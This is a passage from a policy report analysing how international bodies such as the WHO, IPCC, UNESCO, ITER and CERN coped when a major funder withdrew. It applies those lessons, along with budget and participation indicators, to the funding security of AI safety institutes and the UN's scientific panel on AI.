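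The WHO's progress figures make its recovery look more complete than it is. Tedros said in February 2026 that the agency had raised about 85 per cent of its core budget for 2026–27, and in May he projected 90 per cent. But members had cut that budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, as the WHO announced when they approved it. Those amounts are about 67 and 71 per cent of the original budget. The WHO was also using up reserves in 2025, when it spent $3.4 billion and received $3.1 billion, according to the Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*.

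The WHO's workforce fell by almost 10 per cent in 2025, to 8,569, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*. The agency stopped leading some clinical trials on tuberculosis and newborn health and moved some disease surveillance to Germany. It asked donors for $1 billion for emergencies in 2026, a third less than the year before (The Business Times, *WHO cuts appeal for health emergencies by a third*, 2026). In May 2026, as Ebola spread in Central Africa, the British representative complained that the emergency programme was short of money.

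The cuts also fell hardest on headquarters, whose budget shrank by 16 per cent. The Center for Global Development thinks they should have fallen harder elsewhere, because headquarters leads much of the work that benefits every country, such as preparing for pandemics. Governments can see what a country office does for them, so shared work may be easier to cut.

The WHO lost American expertise and data as well as money. Trump's order also recalled American officials who were working with the agency, and within days the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told its staff to stop all contact with it. Other governments can donate money to hire new experts, but they can't supply American laboratories' data on outbreaks.

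The United States had not returned by December 2026, but it has reversed a decision to leave before. President Trump first gave notice of withdrawal in July 2020, and President Biden cancelled it in January 2021, before it took effect.

### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments, much as the International AI Safety Report reviews research on AI. Its authors are unpaid, and voluntary contributions to a trust fund pay for meetings, travel and a small secretariat. The United States gave more than any other country, about $2 million a year, until the first Trump administration cut its support in 2017.

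More than 80 per cent of the panel's 195 member governments had never contributed, according to Climate Action's *Countries to increase financial contributions to the IPCC*. A group of members had already begun looking for more stable funding, including assessed contributions (IPCC, 2017).

Other governments still filled the gap quickly. IPCC (2019) listed ten funders that had increased their contributions in 2018. Three of them, Norway, the European Union and France, gave a total of 3.3 million Swiss francs (about $3.3 million). Singapore, South Africa and Tanzania contributed for the first time. IPCC (2020) reported that the panel's fund received 8.1 million francs in 2018 and 7.7 million in 2019, and that its balance had grown markedly over three years. The panel was therefore receiving more than it spent.

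The second American withdrawal has gone much worse. In February 2025 the Trump administration stopped its officials from attending an IPCC meeting in China, and NASA ended a contract that paid for staff supporting one of the panel's three working groups. In January 2026 Trump ordered a full withdrawal from the panel.

By March 2026 the IPCC was spending more than it received, and its fund was likely to run out soon without more money or cuts, according to IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures, IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline* (2026). IPCC (2026) calculated that contributions would have to be 116 per cent above their 2025 level to cover its planned spending of 32.9 million francs from 2026 to 2029. This implies 2025 contributions of about 3.8 million francs, less than half of what the panel received in 2018.

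The panel now depends on savings from the better years. The panel's calculation implies that the fund held about 14.7 million francs at the start of 2026. If contributions stay at 3.8 million a year and spending follows the plan, that money will last until about the end of 2028, a year before the plan ends. A panel official said around June 2026 that only 19 per cent of the year's budget had arrived (PINA (2026)), though governments may pay later in the year.

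The panel has replaced lost expertise more easily than lost money. American universities and the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, formed an alliance in 2025 to nominate authors after the US government stopped doing so. They could do this because the authors already worked for universities and used published research. An institute testing unreleased AI models could not bypass a government in the same way to recruit experts.

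### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. When design work began in 1992, the United States was one of four equal partners, along with the European Union, Japan and Russia. Congress ended US funding in 1998, and the United States had left by the following year. ITER lost a quarter of its support, but the United States had not been a dominant funder.

The other three partners kept the project but made it smaller. They aimed to halve the cost, reduced the planned fusion power from 1,500 to 500 megawatts and gave up the goal of a reaction that sustains itself without outside heating. The project also closed its design office in San Diego. All four partners had started looking for a cheaper machine before the United States left, so the American exit was not the only reason for the redesign.

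The three completed the new design in 2001, and the United States announced its return in January 2003. China and South Korea also joined the talks that year, and India joined in 2005. Under the agreement the seven partners signed in 2006, the European Union pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each. The United States therefore returned to a cheaper design, with a much smaller share of the cost, after others had continued the project without it.

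### The 66 exits of January 2026

Trump's order of 7 January 2026 lists 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 within it, according to the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). None of them has AI testing or technical AI standards as its main job, but several work on digital policy:

- The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet.
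- The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise helps countries improve their cybersecurity.
- The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs houses the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy.
- The UN Conference on Trade and Development studies the digital economy, and the UN University does some research on AI.

The order does not withdraw the United States from the Network, the International Organization for Standardization or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes widely used AI principles. It also leaves out the UN's scientific panel on AI and the UN agency for digital technology, the International Telecommunication Union. UNESCO and the WHO are missing only because the United States was already leaving them. More exits could follow because, according to the order, a review of further findings is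 continuing.

The administration withdrew because these bodies "no longer serve American interests", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The list includes the IPCC and a similar panel on biodiversity, so doing scientific assessments does not protect a body when a government objects to its subject. That is a bad sign for the UN's AI panel, although the administration wants to lead in AI.

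The list also includes the UN climate convention. In 2025 its members raised its core budget for 2026–27 by 10 per cent to €81.5 million and increased China's share from 15 to 20 per cent, ThePrint reported. They still assigned 22 per cent, about €18 million, to the United States, which may never pay it. Bloomberg Philanthropies, a private charity, had already promised to help fill the gap.

### How the predictions compare

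| Body and year | Funder's share before | Notice in practice | Replaced after about a year | After about three years | Main cuts | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 1984 | 25% of dues | One year | Little | Little | Budget and staff | 2003 |
| UNESCO, 2011 | 22% of dues, under 1% of gifts | None | 49% of the gap for 2012–13, in pledges | Almost none of the dues, some gifts | 336 jobs, projects | 2023 |
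| WHO, 2025 | 22% of dues, nearly a fifth of the whole budget | None for most of the money | About 46%, including a planned rise in dues | Too early | Almost 10% of staff, some trials, emergency work | Not yet |
| IPCC, 2017 | Largest contributor, about $2m a year | Little | All | More than all | None obvious | Yes, before leaving again |
| IPCC, 2025 | Unclear | None | Contributions less than half the 2018 level | Too early | Under discussion | Not yet |
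| ITER, 1998 | 25% of design work | Less than a year | Partners chose a cheaper design | Three partners finished it | Two-thirds of the planned power, one office | 2003 |

Burden-sharing theory predicts partial replacement, and the figures for UNESCO in 2011 and the WHO broadly agree. In the worked example with three states, the others replaced between 24 and 70 per cent of the lost money, depending on the second funder's income. The observed figures of 49 and 46 per cent fall inside that range, but so would many other levels of partial replacement. In the model, the remaining states also keep paying the higher amount, whereas UNESCO's emergency gifts did not become permanent dues.

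ITER comes closest to a k-group, meaning a group just large enough to gain from cooperating even if nobody else contributes. Half a fusion reactor is useless, so the three remaining partners needed a complete machine that they could afford. The idea is less useful for UNESCO and the WHO, because each could lose a fifth of its budget and still run a smaller programme.

All four cases support Keohane's argument that states tend to keep an institution once it exists. UNESCO survived a 19-year American absence, and the United States twice chose to rejoin. But UNESCO still cut jobs and projects after 2011.

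Some cases fit none of these ideas. Britain followed the United States out of UNESCO in the 1980s, although the model predicts that the other members would pay more. In 2025, other WHO donors cut back along with the United States. They may have shared the American complaints or simply needed the money at home.

The theories also don't explain why governments rescued the IPCC in 2018 but not in 2025. The most likely reason is that they faced only one small funding gap in 2018, whereas by 2026 the WHO, the UN climate convention and dozens of other bodies needed money at the same time. The model covers one shared good at a time, so it doesn't account for this competition. If Britain and the United States both cut their AI institutes during a period of widespread budget cuts, other countries would probably replace less of the lost money than the UNESCO figures suggest.

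UNESCO lost its US funding in 2011 because its vote to admit Palestine triggered an old American law that barred such funding. The loss had nothing to do with American decline or the value of UNESCO's programmes, so reading the law would have given a better forecast than any theory of cooperation.

Among AI institutions, the International AI Safety Report should be the easiest to rescue. Like the IPCC, it needs only a small secretariat, which one or two governments could probably afford. AISI would be harder to rescue because its annual budget of about $88 million is larger than the $72 million a year that UNESCO lost from 2012, and UNESCO had almost 200 members to ask for help.

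In most of these cases, the funder that left had also paid a quarter or less of the total, whereas Britain pays for almost all of AISI. If Britain stopped, the other funders would have to rebuild most of its capacity, which none of these four bodies had to do.

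## Which funding rules make contributions last?

Treaty dues are harder to stop quickly than gifts, especially if a state must give at least a year's notice before withdrawing. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has been funded this way since 1954. Shared AI safety institutions mostly depend on national budgets and gifts instead. A bill in Congress would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, but even if it became law, Congress could give the centre less.

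### Ways to make stopping harder

A notice period gives a government, or its successor, time to reconsider. Suppose a government has a 10 per cent chance each year of deciding to stop paying. If it can stop at once, the chance that it pays for all of the next five years is 59 per cent. If it must pay for another year after giving notice, the chance rises to 66 per cent. If governments also cancel half of all notices before they take effect, as President Biden did with the first American notice to the WHO, the chance rises to about 81 per cent.

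A notice period only makes funding last if the departing country keeps paying during it. When the United States gave the WHO notice of withdrawal again in 2025, it immediately stopped most of its voluntary contributions and did not pay its dues.

A government may also hesitate to pay because it doubts that others will. A pledge that takes effect only when others have promised enough removes that risk. In the earlier example, a testing body that cost 80 a year needed money from B, C and D once A had left. They could pledge 40, 27 and 13, each less than the body is worth to that government, on condition that the total reaches 80. If any of them refused, the other two would owe nothing and the body would go unfunded, so none of the three could benefit without paying.

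The same condition can make a body fragile later. If the pledges lapse whenever the total falls below 80, D can end the arrangement by withdrawing its 13. If they lapse only when the total falls below 60, three-quarters of that amount, B and C stay committed when D leaves, but if either B or C leaves, everyone is still released from their pledges.

| Type of money | What discourages a funder from stopping | How it can fail |
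|---|---|---|
| Assessed dues | A debt, and often the loss of voting rights | A state refuses to pay, or leaves |
| Voluntary gifts | Little except embarrassment | Several donors cut at once |
| Earmarked gifts | The donor controls the work and gets the credit | The donor's priorities change |
| Multi-year pledges | Breaking a public promise | A later government revises the promise or lets it expire |
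| Host-state funding | The host would lose jobs, expertise and prestige | One government's decision ends it |
| Threshold pledges | One exit could release the other funders | One exit does release them |

The WHO's members raised everyone's dues in 2025 even as some donors cut back. The increase was long planned, so it only suggests that dues are more durable than donations. But a vote on dues binds every member, so a government that supports an increase knows that the others will owe more too, while a donor can't be sure that other donors will also give more.

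Funds that rely on voluntary contributions can fall far short of their targets. The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, aims to raise at least $300 million a year. At the UN climate conference in November 2026, it raised $50.2 million in new pledges, according to UA.News' *Climate fund raised only $50.2 million at UN conference*. Spain pledged more than half of that. The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia made no pledges.

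Other evidence suggests that rules matter less. Debre and Dijkstra found that treaty terms allowing members to withdraw had no clear effect on whether an organisation survived. States also probably accept strict rules mainly for bodies they already want to keep, so part of the apparent success of strict rules may be due to that existing commitment.

### What donors get from looser rules

Even if dues are safer, governments give a lot in other ways because they want control, according to the political scientist Erin Graham. In *Money and multilateralism* (Graham, 2015), she argues that funding rules are themselves a way of governing an organisation. Members decide together how to spend dues, while a donor that earmarks a gift decides alone. The UN once relied mainly on dues and now relies disproportionately on restricted gifts, which Graham says has made it "increasingly bilateral".

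Earmarking can also make up for a lack of votes. In *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, Graham compared climate funds. Funds associated with development banks gave some states more votes than others. In the UN system, where equal votes are the norm, rich states instead sought permissive earmarking rules, which let them steer the money even though poorer states appeared to have an equal say.

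A shared AI institute that gave every member one vote and banned earmarking would give its richest members little control over their money, so they might pay less or stay out. Graham, in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, expects that returning the UN to unearmarked money would probably reduce its total funding.

Whether an institute should choose secure dues over larger but less certain gifts depends on how long it has to last. Suppose it could have either 70 a year in dues or 100 a year in gifts, with a 15 per cent chance each year, including the first, that the gifts end for good. On average, the gifts would bring in slightly more than the dues over three years (219 against 210) but less over five (315 against 350).

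Earmarking is a particular problem for evaluation because it lets a donor fund tests of a rival's models but not of its own country's. This can happen without anyone voting for it.

### How CERN binds its members

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which members amended in 1971, combines several of these rules. It began as a threshold pledge that took effect only when seven states, including Switzerland as the host, had ratified it and those states were responsible for at least 75 per cent of the contributions.

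No member could then leave for seven years, which covered the construction of the laboratory's first machines. Now, a state that gives notice has to keep paying until the end of the following financial year. If it gave notice on 1 March 2027, it would pay for another 22 months, until 31 December 2028.

Every three years, at least two-thirds of CERN's members have to agree on a scale of contributions, based on each state's average net national income over the latest three years with available figures. If CERN had three members with incomes of 100, 60 and 40, they would pay 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the budget. The members can cap the share any one state pays. With a cap of 40 per cent, the first state would pay 40 per cent and the other two would split the rest in proportion to their incomes, paying 36 and 24 per cent. The members can also reduce the bill of a state with a low income per head.

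According to burden-sharing theory, a state wants to contribute less when its income falls. Under CERN's contribution scale, the state's share falls automatically at the next revision, so it has less reason to threaten to leave.

CERN also discourages states from waiting while others pay for construction. A state that joins late must make a special contribution towards what members have already spent on equipment and buildings, and CERN uses that money to reduce the other members' bills.

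A CERN member that owes more than two years' contributions loses its vote, unless two-thirds of the members agree that the cause was beyond its control. Two-thirds can also expel a member that fails to meet its obligations. But CERN can't seize a government's money, so these penalties work only on a state that wants to stay.

The convention still lets members choose which research programmes to join, provided they take part in at least one of the basic ones, and they pay only for the ones they join. For each programme, the members can set a minimum period of participation and a spending limit for that period. A finance ministry may find it easier to promise several years of payments when it knows the largest possible bill.

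Two members still left CERN. Yugoslavia announced its withdrawal in 1961, the year the seven-year restriction ended, and Spain did so in 1968, according to a library entry for *The obligations of CERN Member States in the event of withdrawal* (2012). Spain rejoined in 1983. Neither country was among CERN's largest funders, so their exits were a much milder test than the one UNESCO faced in 2011.

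### A "CERN for AI"

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identified five concepts of a "CERN for AI" and found no consistent view of its form, function or purpose. The name alone doesn't establish who would pay, in what shares or for how long. A proposal without binding dues and a long exit period would lack the rules that make CERN's income relatively secure.

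Those rules would suit a single laboratory with its own large computers, because members would have to pay for expensive equipment before getting any results. But a seven-year restriction on leaving might be too long, because AI chips become outdated within a few years and members could be committed to a machine that was no longer useful. A fixed period with a spending limit for each generation of computers would fit better. A body that only coordinated existing institutes would need much less money and might manage without such strict terms.

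CERN's scale would also change how much each country pays. Suppose the Network's members split the cost of a laboratory as expensive as AISI, about $88 million a year, in proportion to GDP, with France paying through the EU. The United States would owe about $41 million, the EU $27 million and Britain only $5 million. Britain would save a great deal, but Congress would have to pay four times what it gives CAISI for a body in which the United States had one vote among nine. A cap on the American share would help persuade Congress, but the other members would have to pay more.

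Europe's newest scheme for sharing AI resources among scientists, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), has much looser terms. In October 2026 the European Commission invited companies and charities to pledge support through it. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to pledge. Backers can offer models, computing power, training or money, and the scheme will review pledges every year. This support may give researchers useful tools quickly, but it supplements public funding and couldn't replace a laboratory's regular income.

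### Why authorisation does not guarantee money

The executive branch created CAISI, so in 2025 the Commerce Secretary could change its name and mission without a vote in Congress. Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give it a basis in law. He introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 with one Democrat and three fellow Republicans, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The House Science Committee approved it a week later, 29 to 0.

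The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. The annual amount is twice CAISI's recent budget, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. A different committee writes the appropriations bills and can set a far lower figure. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised more than $15 billion for the National Science Foundation for fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9 billion.

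An agency also does not always need an authorisation of this kind to get money, since CAISI has received $10 million a year without one. The figure in H.R. 9363 could even limit funding, because it is $8 million below the president's request for fiscal 2027 and House rules let members object to spending above an authorised amount, although the House often waives those rules.

This makes Obernolte's amendment for $100 million a year important even though he withdrew it. He called $20 million "insufficient" for the work the bill would give the centre, and he also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher amount but didn't want the question to endanger the bill, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

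A law would still help, because an official who wanted to close the centre would have to persuade Congress or wait. But PolicyRisk notes that the section authorising the centre would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the section would expire in December 2031, three months into fiscal 2032, the last year for which it authorises money. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

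Britain sets budgets further ahead but has not passed a law specifically for AISI. The 2025 Spending Review runs to March 2029, which lets AISI plan its hiring with more confidence than CAISI can. But the review sets totals for whole departments, so ministers can move money away from AISI without changing the total. The Treasury also planned a 2027 review that would reopen the figures for 2028–29. These budgets end a few months before August 2029, the latest date for the next general election, so a new government could soon reconsider AISI's funding.

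The EU sets spending limits for seven years at a time, and governments are now negotiating those for 2028 to 2034. Moving money within the limits is much easier than raising them, so the AI Office will be better protected if the negotiators make room for its work now. In an open letter in November 2026, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists warned that AI funding left out of this budget would not exist before 2035, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). That is somewhat exaggerated, because the EU decides detailed spending every year and revised its current seven-year budget midway, in 2024. The letter's five demands concern investment, talent and competitiveness rather than safety testing, so a larger AI budget could leave the office no better off.

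### When strict rules do harm

A state that objects to its dues can refuse to pay them. The organisation then runs short of cash while its budget still looks secure, which may be worse than openly planning for less. For this reason, the WHO budgeted without American dues in 2025. Researchers at the Geneva Graduate Institute describe states cutting their obligatory contributions as well as their voluntary ones, so making contributions obligatory only partly protects funding.

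Strict terms can also keep states out. The United States joined the WHO in 1948 only after reserving the right to leave. A seven-year commitment to an AI laboratory might attract a few European governments but deter the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Its absence could be acceptable if the laboratory did basic research, but would be a serious loss if the laboratory needed early access to American models.

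Secure funding can keep an institution running after it has stopped being useful, like the inactive economic organisations that Julia Gray called zombies. The risk is greater in AI, where a method that works well on today's models may be useless in three years. An expiry date like the one in H.R. 9363 forces legislators to reconsider the centre, but it also gives opponents a chance to let it lapse.

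But frequent budget decisions let members interfere with the work. The climate panel needed a new budget in December 2026, while its members were arguing about whether to start publishing its next reports in 2028 or 2029. The governments that preferred 2029 proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work, according to a French diplomatic source quoted in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*. They gave way after countries from five continents opposed them and China joined the majority. Members then approved about 10 million Swiss francs ($11.7 million). Since contributions are voluntary, that approval doesn't guarantee the money, much as an authorisation by the US Congress doesn't itself provide funds.

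### How secure the UN's AI panel is

The UN can charge its members dues, but its scientific panel on AI has very little secure money of its own. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asks the secretary-general to provide staff "within existing resources", so other UN offices have to spare people from their current work. It also encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

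The panel borrows its staff from UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The UN office had only a handful of secure posts in September 2025 and relied heavily on gifts, according to Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*. UNESCO is about to lose the United States as a member again. The panel could therefore lose staff to cuts unrelated to AI.

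Governments had a political reason to split the secretariat of the UN's AI panel among several UN bodies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, explains that governments didn't want to give the whole secretariat to the UN's digital office. UN bodies compete for a shrinking supply of donations, and governments wanted to limit those bodies' influence on the panel's experts. Splitting the secretariat spreads the risk of cuts, but it also means no single body has to protect the panel when money is short.

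In February 2026 a journalist asked António Guterres how the UN, which might run out of money by July, could support the panel. He said he was sure he would find funding because the work was of global interest, and that states were obliged to pay their dues, according to the United Nations. The panel published its preliminary report on time. But in June its co-chair Yoshua Bengio told governments that a meeting in Madrid had been vital to the work and asked them to keep funding such meetings, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The first full annual report is due in 2027.

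The known donors to the UN Scientific Panel on AI are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the amounts and conditions are not public. Without the amounts, outsiders can't tell whether the panel could survive losing one donor. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged close links between the panel and donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links could make governments trust the panel less and give them a reason not to pay, though they don't prove that a donor influenced any finding.

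Paying for the panel from UN dues would make it less dependent on donors, but the United States, which normally owes 22 per cent of the regular budget, would then have to help fund a panel whose creation it opposed. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to approve the 40 members despite strong American objections. If the secretariat cost a hypothetical $5 million and Washington refused to pay its share, other governments could easily cover the $1.1 million gap, but a wider dispute over UN dues would be harder to contain.

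The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during the session that opens in September 2027. The resolution sets no end date for the panel, so it could continue without a decision, but its members' three-year appointments end in early 2029. States could use the review to give the panel a few permanent posts, which would cost little and make it less dependent on staff whom other UN bodies can take back.

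## Which signs would show that support is changing?

Enacted budgets, staff numbers and joint tests are the most useful signs that support for a shared AI safety institution is changing. More dramatic events can be misleading. In 2025 and 2026 the US government renamed its institute, dismissed the institute's head and reportedly held up British access to new models, but the institute's funding stayed flat and the administration then asked for more.

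Twelve indicators, seven about money and five about participation, cover most of what outsiders can observe. An indicator's lead time is roughly the time between a change in the indicator and a change in the institution's work. These lead times are judgements based on cases such as UNESCO, the WHO and CAISI, not measured averages.

### Signs in the money

| Indicator | Formula | Public source | Lead time | Common false alarm |
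|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real budget growth | This year's budget ÷ last year's ÷ (1 + inflation) − 1 | Enacted budgets | 6–12 months | A one-off sum for equipment runs out |
| One funder's share | Its payment ÷ all payments | Budgets and annual accounts | Years, because it measures exposure | The share rises because the funder gives more |
| Concentration of funding | Sum of the squared shares | Budgets and annual accounts | Years, for the same reason | The score improves because the largest funder cuts |
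| Share of the parent agency | Institute's budget ÷ parent's budget | Agency budget documents | About a year | The parent shrinks while the institute stands still |
| Gap between request and appropriation | Appropriation ÷ request − 1 | Congressional Research Service reports | 6–18 months from the request | The legislature ignores the request |
| Arrears | Unpaid dues ÷ one year's dues | The organisation's list of contributions | Up to two years | A state pays late every year |
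| Earmarking | Restricted contributions ÷ all contributions | Annual accounts | 1–3 years | A donor adds a restricted gift and cuts nothing |

Unpaid dues can signal changing support for only a few AI bodies, mainly the UN's scientific panel, because the others have no dues. The United States owed the WHO two full years of dues when it left.

Funding concentration is easy to misread. Based on the figures in Mint's *AI oversight*, AISI accounts for about 90 per cent of the two bodies' combined budget and CAISI for about 10 per cent. The squares of those shares add up to 0.82, which measures how concentrated the funding is. Dividing 1 by 0.82 gives 1.2, the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

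| Scenario | Combined budget | Concentration | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current budgets | $98m | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| Congress gives CAISI $28m | $116m | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| Britain adds £40m a year to AISI | $151m | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| Britain cuts AISI to $10m | $20m | 0.50 | 2.0 |

Concentration is useful only alongside total funding, because the worst outcome has the best concentration score. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an extra £120 million in October 2026, and the third row assumes that Britain spreads it over three years. That would be good news for AISI, but it would worsen the concentration score.

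Forecasters also have to use one definition of funding consistently. Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI, but the ratio of their annual budgets is nearly nine. The difference is probably due to the $5 million technology loan that Transformer counts, because AISI's $88 million is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million with the loan included. Counting the loan would make CAISI's flat 2026 budget look like growth of 50 per cent, followed by a sharp fall when the loan ran out.

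Requests for deep cuts have been especially poor predictors of final budgets in the United States. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 57 per cent and NASA's by 24 per cent. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that the final bill gave the foundation $8.8 billion, about 3 per cent less than the year before, and cut NASA's budget slightly.

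The pattern may be repeating. The administration requested $22.8 billion for all the science agencies in the fiscal 2027 bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate draft would give NASA and the foundation alone $33.7 billion, based on figures from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans.

Congress may not grant the increase requested for CAISI, because a legislature that keeps most budgets close to last year's level will refuse large increases as well as large cuts.

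An agency can also end up with less to spend than Congress appropriated. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) says agencies may still have to wait for the White House budget office to release the money. The administration has used "pocket rescissions", in which it proposes cancelling funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress acts. The Democrats who expect to lead the two appropriations committees want to restrict the practice, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) by the law firm Akin.

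### Signs in the work

| Indicator | Formula or coding rule | Public source | Lead time | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers | Full-time equivalents ÷ last year's − 1 | Budget documents, annual reports | 3–12 months | The agency deletes jobs that were already vacant |
| Published joint work | Tests by institutes from at least two countries in the past 12 months, with guidance counted separately | Institutes' websites | None, and it may lag by a year | A large project takes longer than usual |
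| Attendance | 2 for hosting or leading, 1 for taking part, 0 for absence | Reports of meetings and tests | About a year | Officials miss one meeting |
| Model access | Leading models tested before release ÷ leading models released | Developers' safety documents | Weeks | A company staggers one release |
| Formal notice of exit | 1 if a state has given notice, 0 if not | Government orders, treaty records | Six months to a year on paper, sometimes none in practice | A later government cancels the notice |

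Whether staffing appears to be growing or shrinking can depend on which figure is used. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows positions in the account that funds its laboratories falling by 8 per cent, from 2,675 in fiscal 2025 to 2,450 in fiscal 2026, while full-time equivalents rise by 3 per cent, from 2,218 to 2,281. Full-time equivalents are the better measure because they count years of paid work, whereas positions include jobs that may be vacant. However, NIST's 2026 figure for full-time equivalents was still a plan.

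Counting every publication would hide a change in the Network's work. Two joint tests were published in 2025, but none had followed by November 2026. In July 2026, according to UK AISI, three members published essays alongside the Network's first guidance document. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete AI systems, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about setting priorities when resources are limited. The essays may be useful, but an essay by one institute needs much less cooperation than a test that several run together.

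The US institute has gone from full participation in the Network's exercises to none. It scores 2 for the pilot in late 2024, when, according to Singapore AISI, US staff met the British and Singaporean teams every week. It scores 0 for the second exercise because the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists nine participants, every member except the United States. It also took no part in the third, in July 2025.

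NIST reports that CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego that December, which scores 2 again. A forecaster who looked only at earlier events might have predicted an American exit. Hosting a meeting costs less than running a test in ten languages, so forecasters should score meetings and tests separately.

Access scores are volatile because they are based on so few models. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before release but did not receive Mythos 5.1, so its score for these three models is two out of three. If Anthropic had decided differently, the score would have been three out of three.

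### A worked case: CAISI within NIST

CAISI's $11.0 million is 1.3 per cent of the $843.9 million that NIST's laboratory programmes received in fiscal 2026. The fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding to $28.0 million and cut the laboratories' total to $729.2 million, so CAISI's share would almost triple to 3.8 per cent.

Most of that rise comes from CAISI's own growth. Its budget would be 2.55 times as large, and the smaller laboratory budget would multiply CAISI's share by another 1.16. If Congress cut the laboratories as requested but left CAISI at $11.0 million, the share would still rise to 1.5 per cent, which would look like a modest gain in priority even though the centre would have no new money.

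The measured change also depends on which parent body's budget CAISI is compared with. As a share of NIST's whole budget, CAISI's funding would rise from 0.6 to 3.3 per cent, more than a fivefold increase. But the fiscal 2026 total includes outside projects, which make the starting share look too small.

NIST plans to raise its spending on all AI work from $56 million to $73 million, and the whole $17 million increase would go to CAISI. Funding for the rest of NIST's AI work would stay at $45 million, a slight cut after inflation. CAISI's share of NIST's AI money would rise from 20 to 38 per cent. The administration therefore seems to want this particular centre to grow, rather than AI measurement in general.

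NIST also plans to increase its AI positions from 93 to 127. The $17 million works out to $500,000 for each of the 34 new positions, far more than a typical federal salary, so much of the money would probably pay for computing and contracts. Even so, AI positions would grow by 37 per cent, slightly faster than AI spending, which would grow by 30 per cent.

### Which signs misled in 2025 and 2026

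| Sign | What it seemed to suggest | What happened to American money or membership |
|---|---|---|
| The US was absent from joint tests in 2025 | It would leave the Network | It hosted the members that December |
| The Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025 | Funding would fall | The fiscal 2026 appropriation stayed at $10m |
| The administration proposed cutting NIST's research for fiscal 2026 | CAISI might lose money | Congress rejected the cut |
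| The White House removed CAISI's head in April 2026 | It wanted a weaker centre | The administration was seeking $28m for the centre |
| The administration stopped CAISI publishing its assessments in June 2026 | Other countries would get less from it | They did, while the appropriation stayed the same |
| Washington reportedly restricted British access in September 2026 | Cooperation was ending | It reportedly reversed the decision in October |

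The name changes were the least informative signs of changing support. NIST dropped "safety" from its consortium's name while inviting more organisations to join, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). When the Network changed its name, its members promised to "re-double their shared focus" on measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

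The dismissal and the access dispute were poor predictors of the budget, but they showed that the White House wanted more control over CAISI and over who saw new models first. The halt to publishing was the most accurate warning for other countries because it directly reduced what they received. An indicator that doesn't help forecast appropriations can therefore still help forecast what a government will share.

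Some encouraging signs have not yet produced money either. In June 2026 the House Science Committee agreed to give CAISI another task, tracking AI systems that do AI research on their own. At the same session, Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment, which the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, also supported, FedScoop reported. If the bill became law and Congress kept the old budget, CAISI would have to do more work with the same money.

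Applied in January 2025, the theories would have made different forecasts:

| Theory | Forecast for 2025–26 | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Hegemonic stability, benevolent version | The US pays most of the bill and shares the results | Wrong on both |
| Hegemonic stability, coercive version | The US uses access to make others contribute | It reportedly restricted access, but no contribution is known |
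| Krasner's delay | Funding stays flat until a crisis | Right about flat funding, but the request for more came before the July attack |
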